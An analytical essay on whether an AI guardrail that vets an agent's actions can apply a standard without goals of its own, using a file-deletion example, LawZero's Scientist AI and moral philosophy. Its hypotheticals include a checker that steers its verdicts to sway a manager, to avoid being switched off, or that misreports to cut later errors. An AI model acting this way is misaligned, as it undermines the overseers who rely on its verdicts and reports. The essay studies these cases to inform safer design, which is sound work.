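# Can a checker apply a standard without having goals of its own?

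## The checker, the agent and the objection

An AI agent is a system that proposes or takes actions to achieve something, such as running commands, sending messages or editing files on someone's behalf. Agents make mistakes, and some researchers fear that very capable ones will pursue goals that nobody gave them. Developers therefore often add a second system, the checker, which receives each proposed action before it takes effect and returns a verdict, which may be pass, block or a score. Engineers also call the checker a guardrail or a filter. It needs a standard, meaning a criterion that separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

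A checker looks safer than an agent because it proposes nothing and has no task to finish. An old objection is that nothing can judge an action unacceptable without favouring some outcomes over others, so a company that adds a checker to a risky agent has added a second agent, with its own goals and a veto. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what counts as a goal. In the fairly strict sense that matters for safety, a goal is an outcome that a system chooses its outputs to promote, so it would choose different outputs if these stopped promoting that outcome.

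### The file agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to keep its disks from filling up. The agent proposes commands to move, compress and delete files. A checker reviews every command before it runs and blocks those likely to destroy records that have no backup. After a block, the agent can propose something else.

That job description covers three activities. One is applying a fixed standard, in this case whether a backup exists. The checker finds every file the command would delete, looks each one up in the backup index, and passes the command only if all of them have a copy. The verdict depends on the command and the index and involves no forecasting, and a programmer can see from the code why any given command failed.

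Lookups like this are ordinary software engineering. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, analysed the requirements in three benchmarks for agents with narrow jobs, such as handling airline bookings. Fixed checks could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those needed only a simple, lightweight check. When the requirements appeared only in the agent's instructions and the model was left to apply them, it violated enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. But fixed checks need a precise standard. Of the 80 benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 85% contain no verifiable requirement. One has an instruction to refuse anything "unsafe" but no definition of the word, so a lookup cannot apply it.

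Predicting consequences is a different activity, in which the checker estimates the probability of permanent loss if the command runs. The part that makes this estimate, the predictor, has to account for things that no index lists, such as how often backups turn out to be unreadable, whether the accountant keeps her own copies, and whether a typing error will make the command delete the wrong folder. To reach a verdict, the checker also needs a threshold, the estimated risk at which it blocks the command.

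The remaining activity is pursuing an objective, such as keeping the number of lost records low over the year. A checker built for this predicts how many records would be lost over the year if it passed the command and how many if it blocked it. It then returns whichever verdict leads to fewer losses, using the verdict as a means to its objective.

The three would agree on most commands, but they would disagree in the following hypothetical case. The agent proposes to delete a folder of 1,000 scanned delivery notes from 2019. The backup index lists a copy of every note, but about 2% of the company's backups turn out to be unreadable. If this is one of them, the deletion would lose the whole folder for good. The IT manager will decide on Friday whether to buy a second backup server. One more blocked command would persuade her to buy it, which would prevent the loss of about 300 records by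 December.

The lookup passes the command, since every note has a copy. The forecast is 0.02, so the command passes if the company has set its threshold at 5% and is blocked if the threshold is 1%. The checker with the year-long objective blocks the command, because passing it would lose 20 records on average (0.02 × 1,000), whereas blocking it loses none and leads to the purchase of the server.

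Suppose instead that the manager is tired of interruptions and will switch the checker off the next time it blocks a command, after which the agent would lose about 500 records by December. The checker with the objective now passes the command. The lookup's verdict and the forecast don't change, because the command, the index and the condition of the backup are the same. Only the objective makes the verdict depend on the verdict's own consequences. It could even lead the checker to pass a command certain to destroy 50 records without a backup, if the shock of losing them were needed to get the server.

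The three activities give the same verdicts on ordinary commands, so a log of past verdicts may not show which one a given checker performs. This hardly matters for a lookup, which anyone can inspect, but it matters a great deal for a checker that learned its judgement from data.

### Tools, oracles and the Scientist AI

Researchers debated a closely related question in the 2010s. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that an advanced AI could be a "tool" rather than an agent. It would work out options and display them, as a map program displays a route, and people would act on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what was then the Singularity Institute, replied that the difference was smaller than it looked, because a system that can search through plans and rank them already does much of what makes an agent dangerous. In the same year Stuart Armstrong, Anders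 Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed "oracle" AI, which only answers questions, and Bostrom returned to both ideas in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) restate the worry that an oracle's answers have effects. Users act on what an oracle tells them, so an oracle with any real-world goal would have a way to pursue it. An oracle that maximized its long-run accuracy, for instance, might increase it by making the world more predictable. The paper adds that when several different forecasts would each come true if the oracle announced it, even a system that only predicts is in effect free to choose among them. The worry applies more strongly to a checker, because a block takes effect at once, while a person may ignore an oracle's answer.

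Bengio and his co-authors nonetheless proposed a checker on the oracle pattern. Their "Scientist AI" would be non-agentic and consist of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. One of its main uses would be as a guardrail on agents. It would first work out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, then estimate the probability that the agent's proposed output violates at least one of them. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the guardrail would reject the output. For the file agent, the rule about "records" might or might not cover an unsigned draft contract. If any plausible reading covers it, the guardrail would include the risk of losing the draft in its estimate.

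Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. He told The Guardian at the launch that it is theoretically possible to imagine machines with "no self, no goal for themselves", according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop that idea in *The Scientist AI*. They break agency down into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree, and they aim for high intelligence with few affordances and a marked lack of goals. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A checker needs at least one affordance, the veto, so the argument depends mostly on the claim that it lacks goals.

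The fullest defence of that claim so far is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026). They want a predictor that honestly predicts what agents and actions will do, without being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. They rely chiefly on consequence-invariance, a condition under which training never favours a prediction for its effects on the world. Any agency the wider system needs goes into separate code that people can audit. They argue from stated assumptions that training would very rarely produce a dangerous predictor. The argument covers hidden goals the predictor might have, but not honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

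By late 2026 LawZero has a design, a formal argument and a good deal of promised money, but it has not yet demonstrated a working product. In March Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with tests of each component planned at increasing scale. One central component is a procedure that sorts training data into established facts and reports of what somebody claimed. The July paper sets out what this procedure must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. LawZero's accompanying release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the result as a formal case resting on assumptions and points to experiments that could test those assumptions.

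Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA was donating computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale, which suggests that much of that training was still to be done. On 16 September LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD 300 million from Canada and Germany. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported that the plan for the money includes dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives 2027 as the target for the first working products, which would first be used to guard other companies' models.

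These first products may not be good evidence about the long-term design. The Logic reported that LawZero's immediate goal is a tool to attach to existing models, and the 2025 proposal's short-term plan was to adapt existing language models as guardrails. Those models learned by imitating human text, and Bengio and his co-authors suspect that this training can also give a model human-like agency. For that reason, they want to train the eventual Scientist AI from scratch.

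### Five claims inside one objection

The objection that a checker must have goals of its own combines at least five claims, and a person could accept some and reject others. The claims also need different kinds of evidence, because the first three are about concepts and the last is largely about what training does in practice.

1. Judging implies caring. On this view, to judge a deletion unacceptable is already to be against it, much as a person who sincerely calls theft wrong has some motive not to steal. A checker that really judged the file agent's commands, and did not merely sort them, would want the records to survive. LawZero holds the opposite. In LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* the predictor can estimate whether an action violates a moral principle without caring about the principle, where "caring" has a deliberately thin sense: a system cares about the consequences of its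 outputs if those consequences influence the outputs.

2. Every standard is a goal in disguise. Anyone can rewrite "delete nothing that lacks a backup" as "bring about a year in which nobody deletes anything that lacks a backup". The trick is general. Give every course of events that respects the rule a score of one and every other course of events a score of zero, and a checker that enforces the rule looks like a system trying to maximize the score. If the rewriting is harmless, then nothing is left of what philosophers call a side constraint, a limit on each action that is not also a target to promote.

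3. Turning a forecast into a verdict needs preferences. Nothing in the figure 0.02 settles whether the delivery notes may go. The company has to weigh a small chance of losing them against the nuisance of a full disk, and a checker with a threshold carries some such weighing inside it. LawZero's own vocabulary lends the claim support. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a classifier which learns by ordinary likelihood is not goal-directed, but that one which artificially gives double weight to one class does have a preference. A checker that treats a missed loss as worse than a needless block appears to be doing something similar.

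4. A blocked action changes the world, so the checker optimizes. After a year of blocks the company's disks hold records that they would otherwise have lost. Plans of the agent's that relied on risky deletions have failed and others have gone through. Someone who compared the disks with and without the checker would find a consistent push in one direction, and on this claim the push is optimization, and whatever optimizes has an objective.

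5. Training will give a capable checker goals. A hand-written lookup has nowhere to keep a goal, but a large learned model might. Nor can designers escape by keeping the checker simple, at least by Bengio's lights: he told The Guardian that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. Suppose the company trains a dozen versions of its checker and keeps the one under which the fewest records disappeared last quarter. It has then selected for whatever verdicts had that result, and these could include a well-timed block in the week of a budget decision.

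### Selection pressure and steering

Much of the fourth claim's persuasiveness comes from the word "optimizes", and people use the related phrase "optimization pressure" for two things that don't always occur together.

A checker exerts selection pressure when it blocks some proposed actions and so changes which ones are carried out. Suppose the file agent proposes 10,000 commands in a year, and 200 of them would delete something without a backup. With the lookup in place, only the other 9,800 run. This effect is real and may be large, but it doesn't require the checker to have a goal. The lookup would block the same 200 commands even if every file it protected turned out to be worthless, or if the company had gone bankrupt overnight.

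Steering means giving verdicts because of what they will bring about. The checker with the year-long objective steers when it blocks the deletion of the delivery notes for the sake of Friday's purchase. It also exerts selection pressure, since its blocks change what gets through, and the two effects can look alike if they aren't examined closely.

The published terminology does not distinguish the pressure a filter exerts by blocking actions from the pressure training exerts on a predictor. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues warn of "optimization pressure to steer the world", which would arise if developers chose among versions of a predictor by comparing their errors after deployment. This pressure acts on the predictor during training and might lead it to steer. They also write of a "selection pressure" toward outputs that steer, which is again an effect of training. A critic who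 says that a filter exerts optimization pressure and a designer who replies that the predictor is under none may therefore both be right.

The case of the IT manager suggests testing a checker by varying only what its verdict would lead to, while keeping the command, the standard and the risk fixed. If the verdict changes, the checker steers. Developers can tell whether the lookup steers by reading its code. They can't do this with a learned checker, so they have to run the test on cases they think of, and a checker that steers only in situations nobody tried would pass.

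## Does judging something unacceptable imply wanting to prevent it?

The claim that judging implies caring is a generalization from people. Someone who judges that she ought to keep a promise usually feels some pull to keep it, and if an argument changes her mind, the pull usually goes too. Other judgements need not come with a pull to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006, revised 2016) gives the example of a person who is sure that an antibiotic will cure an infection but feels no inclination to take it. A checker may have wishes of its own if its verdicts are like the judgement about the promise, but it need not if they are like the belief about the antibiotic.

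### The detective's list and the shopper's list

In her 1957 book *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a shopper's list of things to buy with the list made by a detective who follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may be identical, but they are used differently. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that when list and basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, whereas the shopper corrects the basket. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are like the detective's list because contrary facts count against them, while desires are like the shopper's because a person can go on wanting something that the world fails to provide.

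Part of a verdict is like the detective's list and part is like the shopper's. For example, the file agent's checker might find that a command would delete a file with no backup. If that finding is wrong because the index is out of date, the engineers correct the finding rather than destroy the backup to make it true. They would correct a forecast of 0.02 in the same way, so findings and forecasts belong with the detective's list. "Block" is more like an item on the shopper's list, because it is an order. If the command runs anyway, the fault lies with whatever ran it.

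But a record can lead to an order even if whoever keeps it wants nothing. Suppose the shop's owner wires the exit so that the door locks whenever the detective's list includes something that the till has not registered. The list now has effects, but it is still a record. The detective still checks it against the basket, and the owner is the one who wants the door to lock. If the detective began to leave items off so that a friend could get out, he would be steering, because he would be choosing entries for their effects. The company that connects a checker to its agent is in the owner's position, so the order in a verdict can come from the company while the checker supplies only the record.

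### Internalism, externalism and the amoralist

This doesn't settle the matter, because moral judgements seem to belong on both lists. A person who judges that stealing is wrong is trying to get something right, as the detective is, but she is usually also disposed to act on her judgement. Motivational internalists hold that this connection is necessary, so nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being at least slightly motivated to do it. They allow that other desires can outweigh the motive and that depression or weakness of will can defeat it. Externalists hold that the connection is contingent. They think a moral judgement motivates only in combination with a desire that most people have, such as sympathy or the wish to do right.

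Michael Smith defended internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994) by considering what happens when people change their moral views. Suppose a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic becomes convinced that abortion is permissible. Most people would expect her to stop protesting. Smith thinks an externalist can explain this only by saying she has a standing desire to do whatever is right. He calls caring only about doing right a "fetish", because good people care directly about justice and about those they love. David Copp and Sigrun Svavarsdottir reply that a person can have both the general desire and the direct concerns. If they are right, the motive comes from a desire separate from the judgement, and a designer might be able to build a system that makes the judgement without having the desire.

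Much of the dispute is about an imagined person called the amoralist, who makes moral judgements but is unmoved by them. Externalists say that we can conceive of such a person, so the connection between moral judgement and motivation can't be necessary. Smith and other internalists answer that the amoralist doesn't really make moral judgements. They can appeal to R. M. Hare's observation that people sometimes use moral words in "inverted commas". For example, an unrepentant criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence might tell the court that he knows what he did was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong.

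That answer suits the criminal better than some other cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has worked for the sick and poor for 20 years because she judged that she ought to. She decides that she has done enough and loses the motive, but she still judges that she ought to carry on. She isn't depressed and appears to mean what she says. Some internalists have responded by loosening the connection between moral judgement and motivation, so that her judgement counts as moral because her earlier judgements moved her. Jon Tresan considers a version in which a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. A checker could meet that condition without any motive of its own, if the people whose words it learned from count as its community.

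Even strict internalism doesn't quite imply that a checker who judges an action unacceptable will want to prevent it, because internalism concerns the judge's own conduct. As Bromwich (2013) formulates it, if I sincerely judge that I morally ought to do something, I will be motivated to do it. The checker, however, judges what the agent may do. Someone can think that her neighbour ought not to skip jury duty and have no inclination to stop him, since she doesn't think it is her job. An internalist needs the further judgement "I ought to prevent it" to get from "this deletion is wrong" to a motive for preventing it.

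Noncognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes such as desires rather than describe facts, so they can argue more directly that judging something wrong implies wanting to prevent it. For them, anyone who calls the deletion wrong is already against it, whoever carries it out. But on this view a system with no such attitudes isn't making a moral judgement at all, and its designers can ask whether the job required one.

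According to the Humean theory of motivation, which is probably still the dominant view, a belief never motivates anyone without a desire. A system that only estimates probabilities has at most beliefs, so if the Humeans are right, it doesn't acquire a goal by judging. Internalists would deny that its outputs are moral judgements, while externalists could accept them as moral judgements that lack a motive.

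The claim that judging implies caring is a more serious problem if the Humeans are wrong. Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and Russ Shafer-Landau have held that a moral belief can motivate without any prior desire. Margaret Little has defended that position against the objection that no mental state can have both directions of fit. She suggests that one state could be both a belief that something ought to be promoted and a desire that it come about, because the belief and the desire are directed at different propositions. If so, a system might acquire a motive that nobody gave it by becoming good enough at forming moral beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as open and leaves unclear whether conceptual analysis or evidence about people could resolve it.

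### Patients with ventromedial damage

Adina Roskies, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought evidence about people could at least refute internalism. People need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, to generate emotions normally, especially social emotions. Adults who suffer damage there can keep their intelligence and knowledge of social rules but behave badly and make poor decisions. Roskies called them "walking counterexamples" to internalism in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003).

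Roskies presents internalists with a dilemma. They can say, as Smith does, that moral judgement motivates anyone who is practically rational. But if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, the thesis is true by definition and uninteresting. If they say instead that moral belief always brings some motivation, the patients are counterexamples. The patients reason about moral questions at a normal level and give the same answers as other people, but don't reliably act on them. They also lack the change in skin conductance that emotionally charged stimuli produce in healthy people, and she takes this as evidence that the motivation is missing.

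Skin conductance measures motivation indirectly and might not detect a weak motive. Leary (2017) argues in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* that the patients form weaker judgements about what they ought to do when they are making decisions. She says their motivation is correspondingly weak, and their standing desires for larger and quicker rewards outweigh it. Internalists can accept this because the patients still have some motivation. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine have offered several other replies, including that the patients are motivated and that they use moral words only in inverted commas.

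The patients' moral judgement may not be fully intact either. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues found that six patients with damage on both sides of the region gave abnormally "utilitarian" answers to certain moral dilemmas. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) found a further abnormality in how such patients judge people who mean to do harm. Both studies are small, but they make it harder to claim that the patients judge exactly as everyone else does and merely fail to care. Roskies herself conceded in 2007 that the evidence was inconclusive, because nobody had yet done the best-designed tests of these patients' thinking and behaviour. Researchers can look for a similar split between judgement and conduct in language models, where tests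 are much easier to repeat.

One exchange in this debate bears directly on checkers. Michael Cholbi argued that the patients might reason well about morality without holding the moral beliefs they reason with. For example, they might accept that if enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, yet have no view on whether enslaving people is wrong. Roskies replied in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006) that someone with only such conditional beliefs could not answer the question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" The patients can, and they give the usual answer. If Cholbi says they merely suppose that slavery is wrong, he has to explain why this supposition isn't a belief without assuming that all moral beliefs motivate.

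Roskies's account of the patients seems better than Cholbi's, but Cholbi's would describe a checker well. The company supplies the premise that no file may go without a backup, and the checker only has to work out what follows for a given command. It can do that without accepting the premise as its own view.

### Judging from somebody else's point of view

People often apply standards they don't hold themselves. A lawyer who considers a tax absurd can still tell a client that he must pay it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such remarks detached statements, and *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) discusses two of his examples. In one, an Orthodox Jew who doesn't know his religious law well asks a Catholic friend, an expert in Rabbinical law, what he should do. The friend tells him, and both understand that he is describing what Orthodox law requires, not giving his own opinion of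 how anyone should live. In the other, a meat-eater at a dinner party warns a vegetarian companion, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Another vegetarian could use the same words to express her own conviction.

Detached statements differ somewhat from Hare's inverted commas. The criminal in court tells nobody anything new when he repeats a word that other people apply to what he did, while the Catholic expert works out an answer that his friend doesn't have. The expert may have to interpret difficult texts and extend them to a case he hasn't been asked about before, so a detached judgement can require considerable skill.

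McBride proposes that the "ought" in the expert's claim covers the whole conditional: "You ought to make it the case that, if you intend to live by Orthodox law, you do so-and-so." A person can comply equally well by doing so-and-so or by giving up the intention. McBride rejects the reading one might expect, "If you intend to live by Orthodox law, then you ought to do so-and-so," because it would let people create obligations merely by intending things. Anyone who intended to be a serial killer, for example, would be obliged to murder several people.

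McBride presents the analysis as a serious option, not as proven, but it suits a checker's verdict well. On this analysis, blocking the deletion of an unsigned contract means that the company should not both keep its backup rule and run this command. The company could comply by leaving the file alone or by repealing the rule. The verdict doesn't imply that the rule is good, or that the checker would be worse off without it.

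LawZero wants its predictor to judge moral violations in roughly this way, and it considers the predictor's indifference to the principles an advantage. LawZero says the training doesn't produce a sycophant or a schemer, but doesn't produce a saint either. The designers mark which outcomes count as harmful, and the predictor estimates how probable they are. The evaluation therefore comes from people, much as the religious law in Raz's example comes from the friend's religion.

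The planned training data have a similar feature. LawZero would separate established facts from reports of what people said, and would file a sentence like "Red is the best color" among the reports, as an expression of the speaker's preference. It would presumably file "Breaking promises is wrong" there too, which is close to putting inverted commas around every moral claim in the data.

LawZero has the predictor estimate from the evidence whether a contested claim is true. That makes good sense for a forecast of global temperatures, but it is much less clear what evidence would settle whether breaking promises is wrong. Developers would do better to ask the predictor whether an action violates a named principle, which it can answer in a detached way, without endorsing the principle.

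LawZero uses "caring" in a thin sense that concerns only whether consequences influence outputs, which also differs from the internalists' sense. A checker with a faint aversion to wrongdoing that never altered a verdict would not care in LawZero's sense, but a checker that made no moral judgements and chose its verdicts to protect its own budget would. The second checker is the safety problem, so whether internalism is true does not settle whether checkers are safe.

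### Whether a detached judge can handle new cases

Some philosophers think a detached judge lacks something important. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Jacob Sparks holds that moral judgements both represent something and motivate, and that how they come out must matter to the judge. Such judgements let people step back from what they are inclined or ordered to do and ask whether it would be right. He thinks a system trained to predict human moral judgements could not do this. It would copy the opinions of imperfect people at one time and place, and might help to keep moral thinking from changing.

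Sparks may well be right about general-purpose AI that acts across many kinds of situation. A checker has a narrower job, but his argument identifies a real drawback even there. Suppose a former customer has a legal right to have the company erase her records, and she uses it. The file agent proposes to delete the only copy, and the checker blocks the command under the backup rule. A conscientious archivist would see that whoever wrote the rule hadn't thought of this case and that the rule ought to give way. The lookup has no way to evaluate the rule it applies, so somebody else has to notice the mistake.

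The company could instead give its checker a vaguer standard, such as "block reckless deletions", and hope the checker would recognize the exception. But a judge who doesn't share the purpose behind a vague standard may not be able to apply it to new cases. "Reckless" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives "kind", "selfish" and "cruel" as examples and contrasts them with thin terms like "right" and "bad".

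In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), John McDowell argued that the things covered by an evaluative concept such as recklessness may share no feature that a person could recognize without the evaluative outlook behind the concept. Philosophers now call this the shapelessness thesis. McDowell accepts that evaluative differences depend on ordinary ones, so if one deletion is reckless and another isn't, they must also differ in some ordinary respect. But it doesn't follow that all reckless deletions share an ordinary feature.

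It would be reckless to delete the only copy of a contract the day before a hearing, to clear a log during an audit even if the computer could regenerate it in a minute, or to remove a folder of photographs that a colleague was still editing even if every one had a backup. File size, age and backup status don't define this group. Someone who had memorized the three cases without seeing why they belong together wouldn't know how to judge a fourth.

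McDowell's argument is a good one against replacing a vague standard with a list of features, but a weaker one for the claim that the checker must care. It requires only that the judge understand the outlook, and people can understand an outlook they don't share. Raz's Catholic expert does, and so does a skilled bully. The bully has no objection to cruelty, but he can extend the concept to remarks nobody has made before, and he knows exactly which one would be cruel to a particular child.

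McDowell and Little also hold that a virtuous person's complete understanding of a situation brings the motivation with it. They could answer that the bully understands cruelty only well enough for his own purposes and would miss cases that a kind person would notice. They may be right. If so, a checker would have to be moved by vague standards to apply them as well as the best human judges do, and an unmoved checker would make more mistakes. How many more is an empirical question. The company only needs its checker to understand recklessness well enough that it lets few reckless commands through.

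Roskies's own account of her patients offers some evidence for McDowell's side. She suggests that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. This would explain why people whose ventromedial cortex is damaged early in life fail to learn moral concepts, while those injured as adults retain theirs. The adult cases therefore show, at most, that people who once cared can keep making moral judgments after they stop caring. The kind of checker LawZero has in mind would have to learn moral concepts without ever having cared.

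Still, a child learns what cruelty is partly through her own feelings, from a fairly small number of examples. A large model has an enormous record of judgements by people who had those feelings, and it might recover the pattern from them. If it recovered only part of the pattern, it could agree with people on every familiar case and still misjudge the erasure request. Its response to that request would depend on how training had filled in the rest of the pattern.

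## Standards that constrain and standards that set a goal

A checker with no motives could still have a goal if its standard contained one. If the backup rule only restates a goal, then even the lookup has one. Moral philosophers have argued about this kind of restatement for half a century, because much of ordinary morality seems to consist of limits on what people may do, and it isn't obvious that these limits are also goals.

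### One violation to prevent five

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates them with a killer who is about to murder three people and a bystander who can stop him only by killing an innocent fourth person. If the right not to be killed set a goal, the bystander should kill one person to keep the number of murders down. Nozick held that he must not, because the right limits what each person may do in pursuit of any end, including protecting that same right. He called the opposing view a "utilitarianism of rights" (Brown 2011, *Consequentialize This*). It has the structure of utilitarianism, but its goal is to minimize violations of rights rather than to maximize happiness.

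Philip Pettit later drew a more general distinction between honouring a value and promoting it. A politician who honours honesty tells no lies, while one who promotes it tries to make public life more honest, and might lie about a crooked rival to keep him out of office. In people these are attitudes, but a machine with no attitudes can show the same two patterns of choice.

Suppose the disk is almost full and the file agent proposes to delete a folder of engineering drawings that has no backup. If the checker blocks the command, the disk will fill overnight and set off an emergency script that the checker doesn't review. The script will delete five other folders, which also have no backups and are each worth as much as the drawings. If the checker allows the command, it will free enough space to keep the script from starting.

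A checker that applies the backup rule as a constraint blocks the command because the drawings have no copy, while a checker that minimizes violations passes it because that means one loss instead of five. Every loss in this case is of the kind the rule forbids, so the checkers differ only in whether they allow one violation to prevent others. The minimizer also has to estimate the probability *p* that the script will run. Blocking loses 5*p* folders on average and passing loses one, so it passes the command when *p* is above 20%. The first checker doesn't need this estimate because it blocks the command whatever *p* is.

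Accuracy can also be a goal, as a similar case involving a false verdict shows. Suppose the checker must also state whether every file has a copy, and five wrong entries in its index will lead it to make five false statements next week. Today's command is harmless, but if the checker falsely states that a copy is missing, an engineer will rebuild the index and correct the entries. A checker that minimizes its false statements over the month would misreport today's command to prevent the five later errors, but a checker that must report what the index shows would not.

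Unlike the bystander, who only has to avoid killing anyone himself, a checker exists to stop somebody else's violations, but reducing violations need not be the checker's own goal. Nozick distinguished having a right from having a claim on anyone to protect it, and in his account people who want protection generally have to arrange it, for example by hiring someone. A shop that wants fewer thefts might hire a guard to stop customers leaving by the front door without a receipt. He can do that job perfectly while thieves climb out of a back window, because his instructions concern only the door. The company can likewise give its checker a rule about the checker's own output, which is to return "block" for any command that would delete a file without a backup.

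### A utility function for any behaviour

The claim that every standard is a goal also has a mathematical version, which is harder to dismiss. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. A system maximizes expected utility if it always picks the option with the highest average number, weighting each outcome by its probability. Anything can count as an outcome under this definition, including a complete record of what the checker receives and returns. The checker therefore maximizes a function that assigns 1 each time it returns whatever it does in fact return, and 0 otherwise.

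A checker that has jammed and passes everything also maximizes some function, and so does one that blocks every command with an even number of letters. Nozick anticipated this in an early paper, where he allowed that one might always find a "gimmicky real-valued function" whose maximization mirrors a person's moral views in some area.

The trick matters in AI safety because some people wrongly take decision theory to show that a very intelligent machine must have goals. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximizing expected utility. People who break such conditions can lose out by their own standards. For example, someone who would pay a penny to swap cocoa for coffee, another to swap coffee for tea and a third to swap tea for cocoa can end up with the cocoa he started with, three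 pennies poorer. A very intelligent machine would presumably avoid such losses, so it would look like a utility maximizer.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that this conclusion doesn't follow. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so a system can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. She thinks coherence arguments still give some push towards goals.

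Shah's argument shows that we can't use the gimmicky function to find a goal in the checker. We would have to know every verdict before writing the function down, so it predicts nothing, and it would make the jammed checker an agent too.

Grace's point matters more for some checkers than for others. The man with the cocoa loses by his own standards because he would rather keep his pennies. The lookup has no preferences about what happens after its verdict, so inconsistency can't make it lose in this way. A learned checker that already had some conflicting preferences about outcomes might do better by its own standards if it made those preferences consistent.

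### Building the rule into the outcome

Moral philosophers have a less gimmicky method, called consequentializing. In James Dreier's recipe, which Brown quotes, the features of an action that are relevant under a moral theory are built into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, the broken promise gets a negative weight that no amount of any other good can offset. Douglas Portmore is another prominent defender of the method.

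The recipe must be applied carefully to side constraints, because a ranking that only counts broken promises as bad would favor breaking one promise to prevent two from being broken. *Consequentializing Constraints* describes two ways to avoid this. A theory can forbid breaking a promise in pursuit of any end, or it can require each person to minimize the number of promises they break themselves and to put that end ahead of minimizing the total number broken by everyone.

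For the checker, the candidates are three utility functions:

- *U-total* is minus the number of folders without a backup that anyone deletes during the year.
- *U-own* is minus the number of such folders lost during the year because this checker wrongly passed a command.
- *U-now* is 1 if the present verdict is the one the backup rule requires, and 0 if it isn't.

In the emergency script case, U-total favours passing the command, since −1 is better than −5. U-own favours blocking it, because the script's deletions don't count against the checker. But suppose a faulty update, due at midnight, will make the checker itself wrongly pass five commands tomorrow, each of which deletes a folder. If today's command destroys the drawings, the engineers will investigate, find the fault and cancel the update. In this case, U-own also favours passing the command.

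| Standard | The script would delete five folders | The checker would wrongly pass five commands tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Backup rule as a constraint | Block | Block |
| U-now | Block | Block |
| U-own | Block | Pass |
| U-total | Pass | Pass |

Only U-now matches the constraint in both cases, so a ranking of outcomes must be specific to one checker at one moment to imitate a side constraint.

U-own has another drawback. *Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better* (2019) objects that theories which rank outcomes differently for each agent allow cases where everyone has more reason to prefer the world in which all act impermissibly. Two checkers could be in a similar position if each guards one server and minimizes only its own wrong passes. Say that a wrong pass by either one today would expose a fault that will otherwise make the other wrongly pass two commands tomorrow. Each blocks today, because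 a wrong pass would add to its own count and reduce only the other's. Each then makes two mistakes tomorrow. If both had broken the rule today, each would have made only one mistake, so both would gain from an agreement to break it. Under U-now they would not, because tomorrow's mistakes don't count in today's verdict.

### Rules that no single ranking reproduces

Brown argues that some moral theories can't be consequentialized, even under a generous definition of consequentialism. He counts a moral theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds, the same for everyone, such that the right actions are always those with the best available outcome. He then proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions, each of which excludes some familiar views.

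One condition is that the theory's verdict must be the same for any two people who face the same alternatives. Side constraints don't meet this condition. Suppose that in one world I violate someone's right and you violate no one's, and in a second world you violate someone's right and I violate no one's. Under the constraint, I must choose the second world and you must choose the first, so no shared ranking of the two worlds can match both verdicts.

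Another is that some option must always be permissible. The former customer discussed earlier has a legal right to have her records erased, but the only copy has no backup. If a company absolutely forbids both deleting unbacked files and refusing lawful erasure requests, both verdicts are wrong by its rules. A complete ranking of two options always puts at least one at the top, so it can't reproduce this standard.

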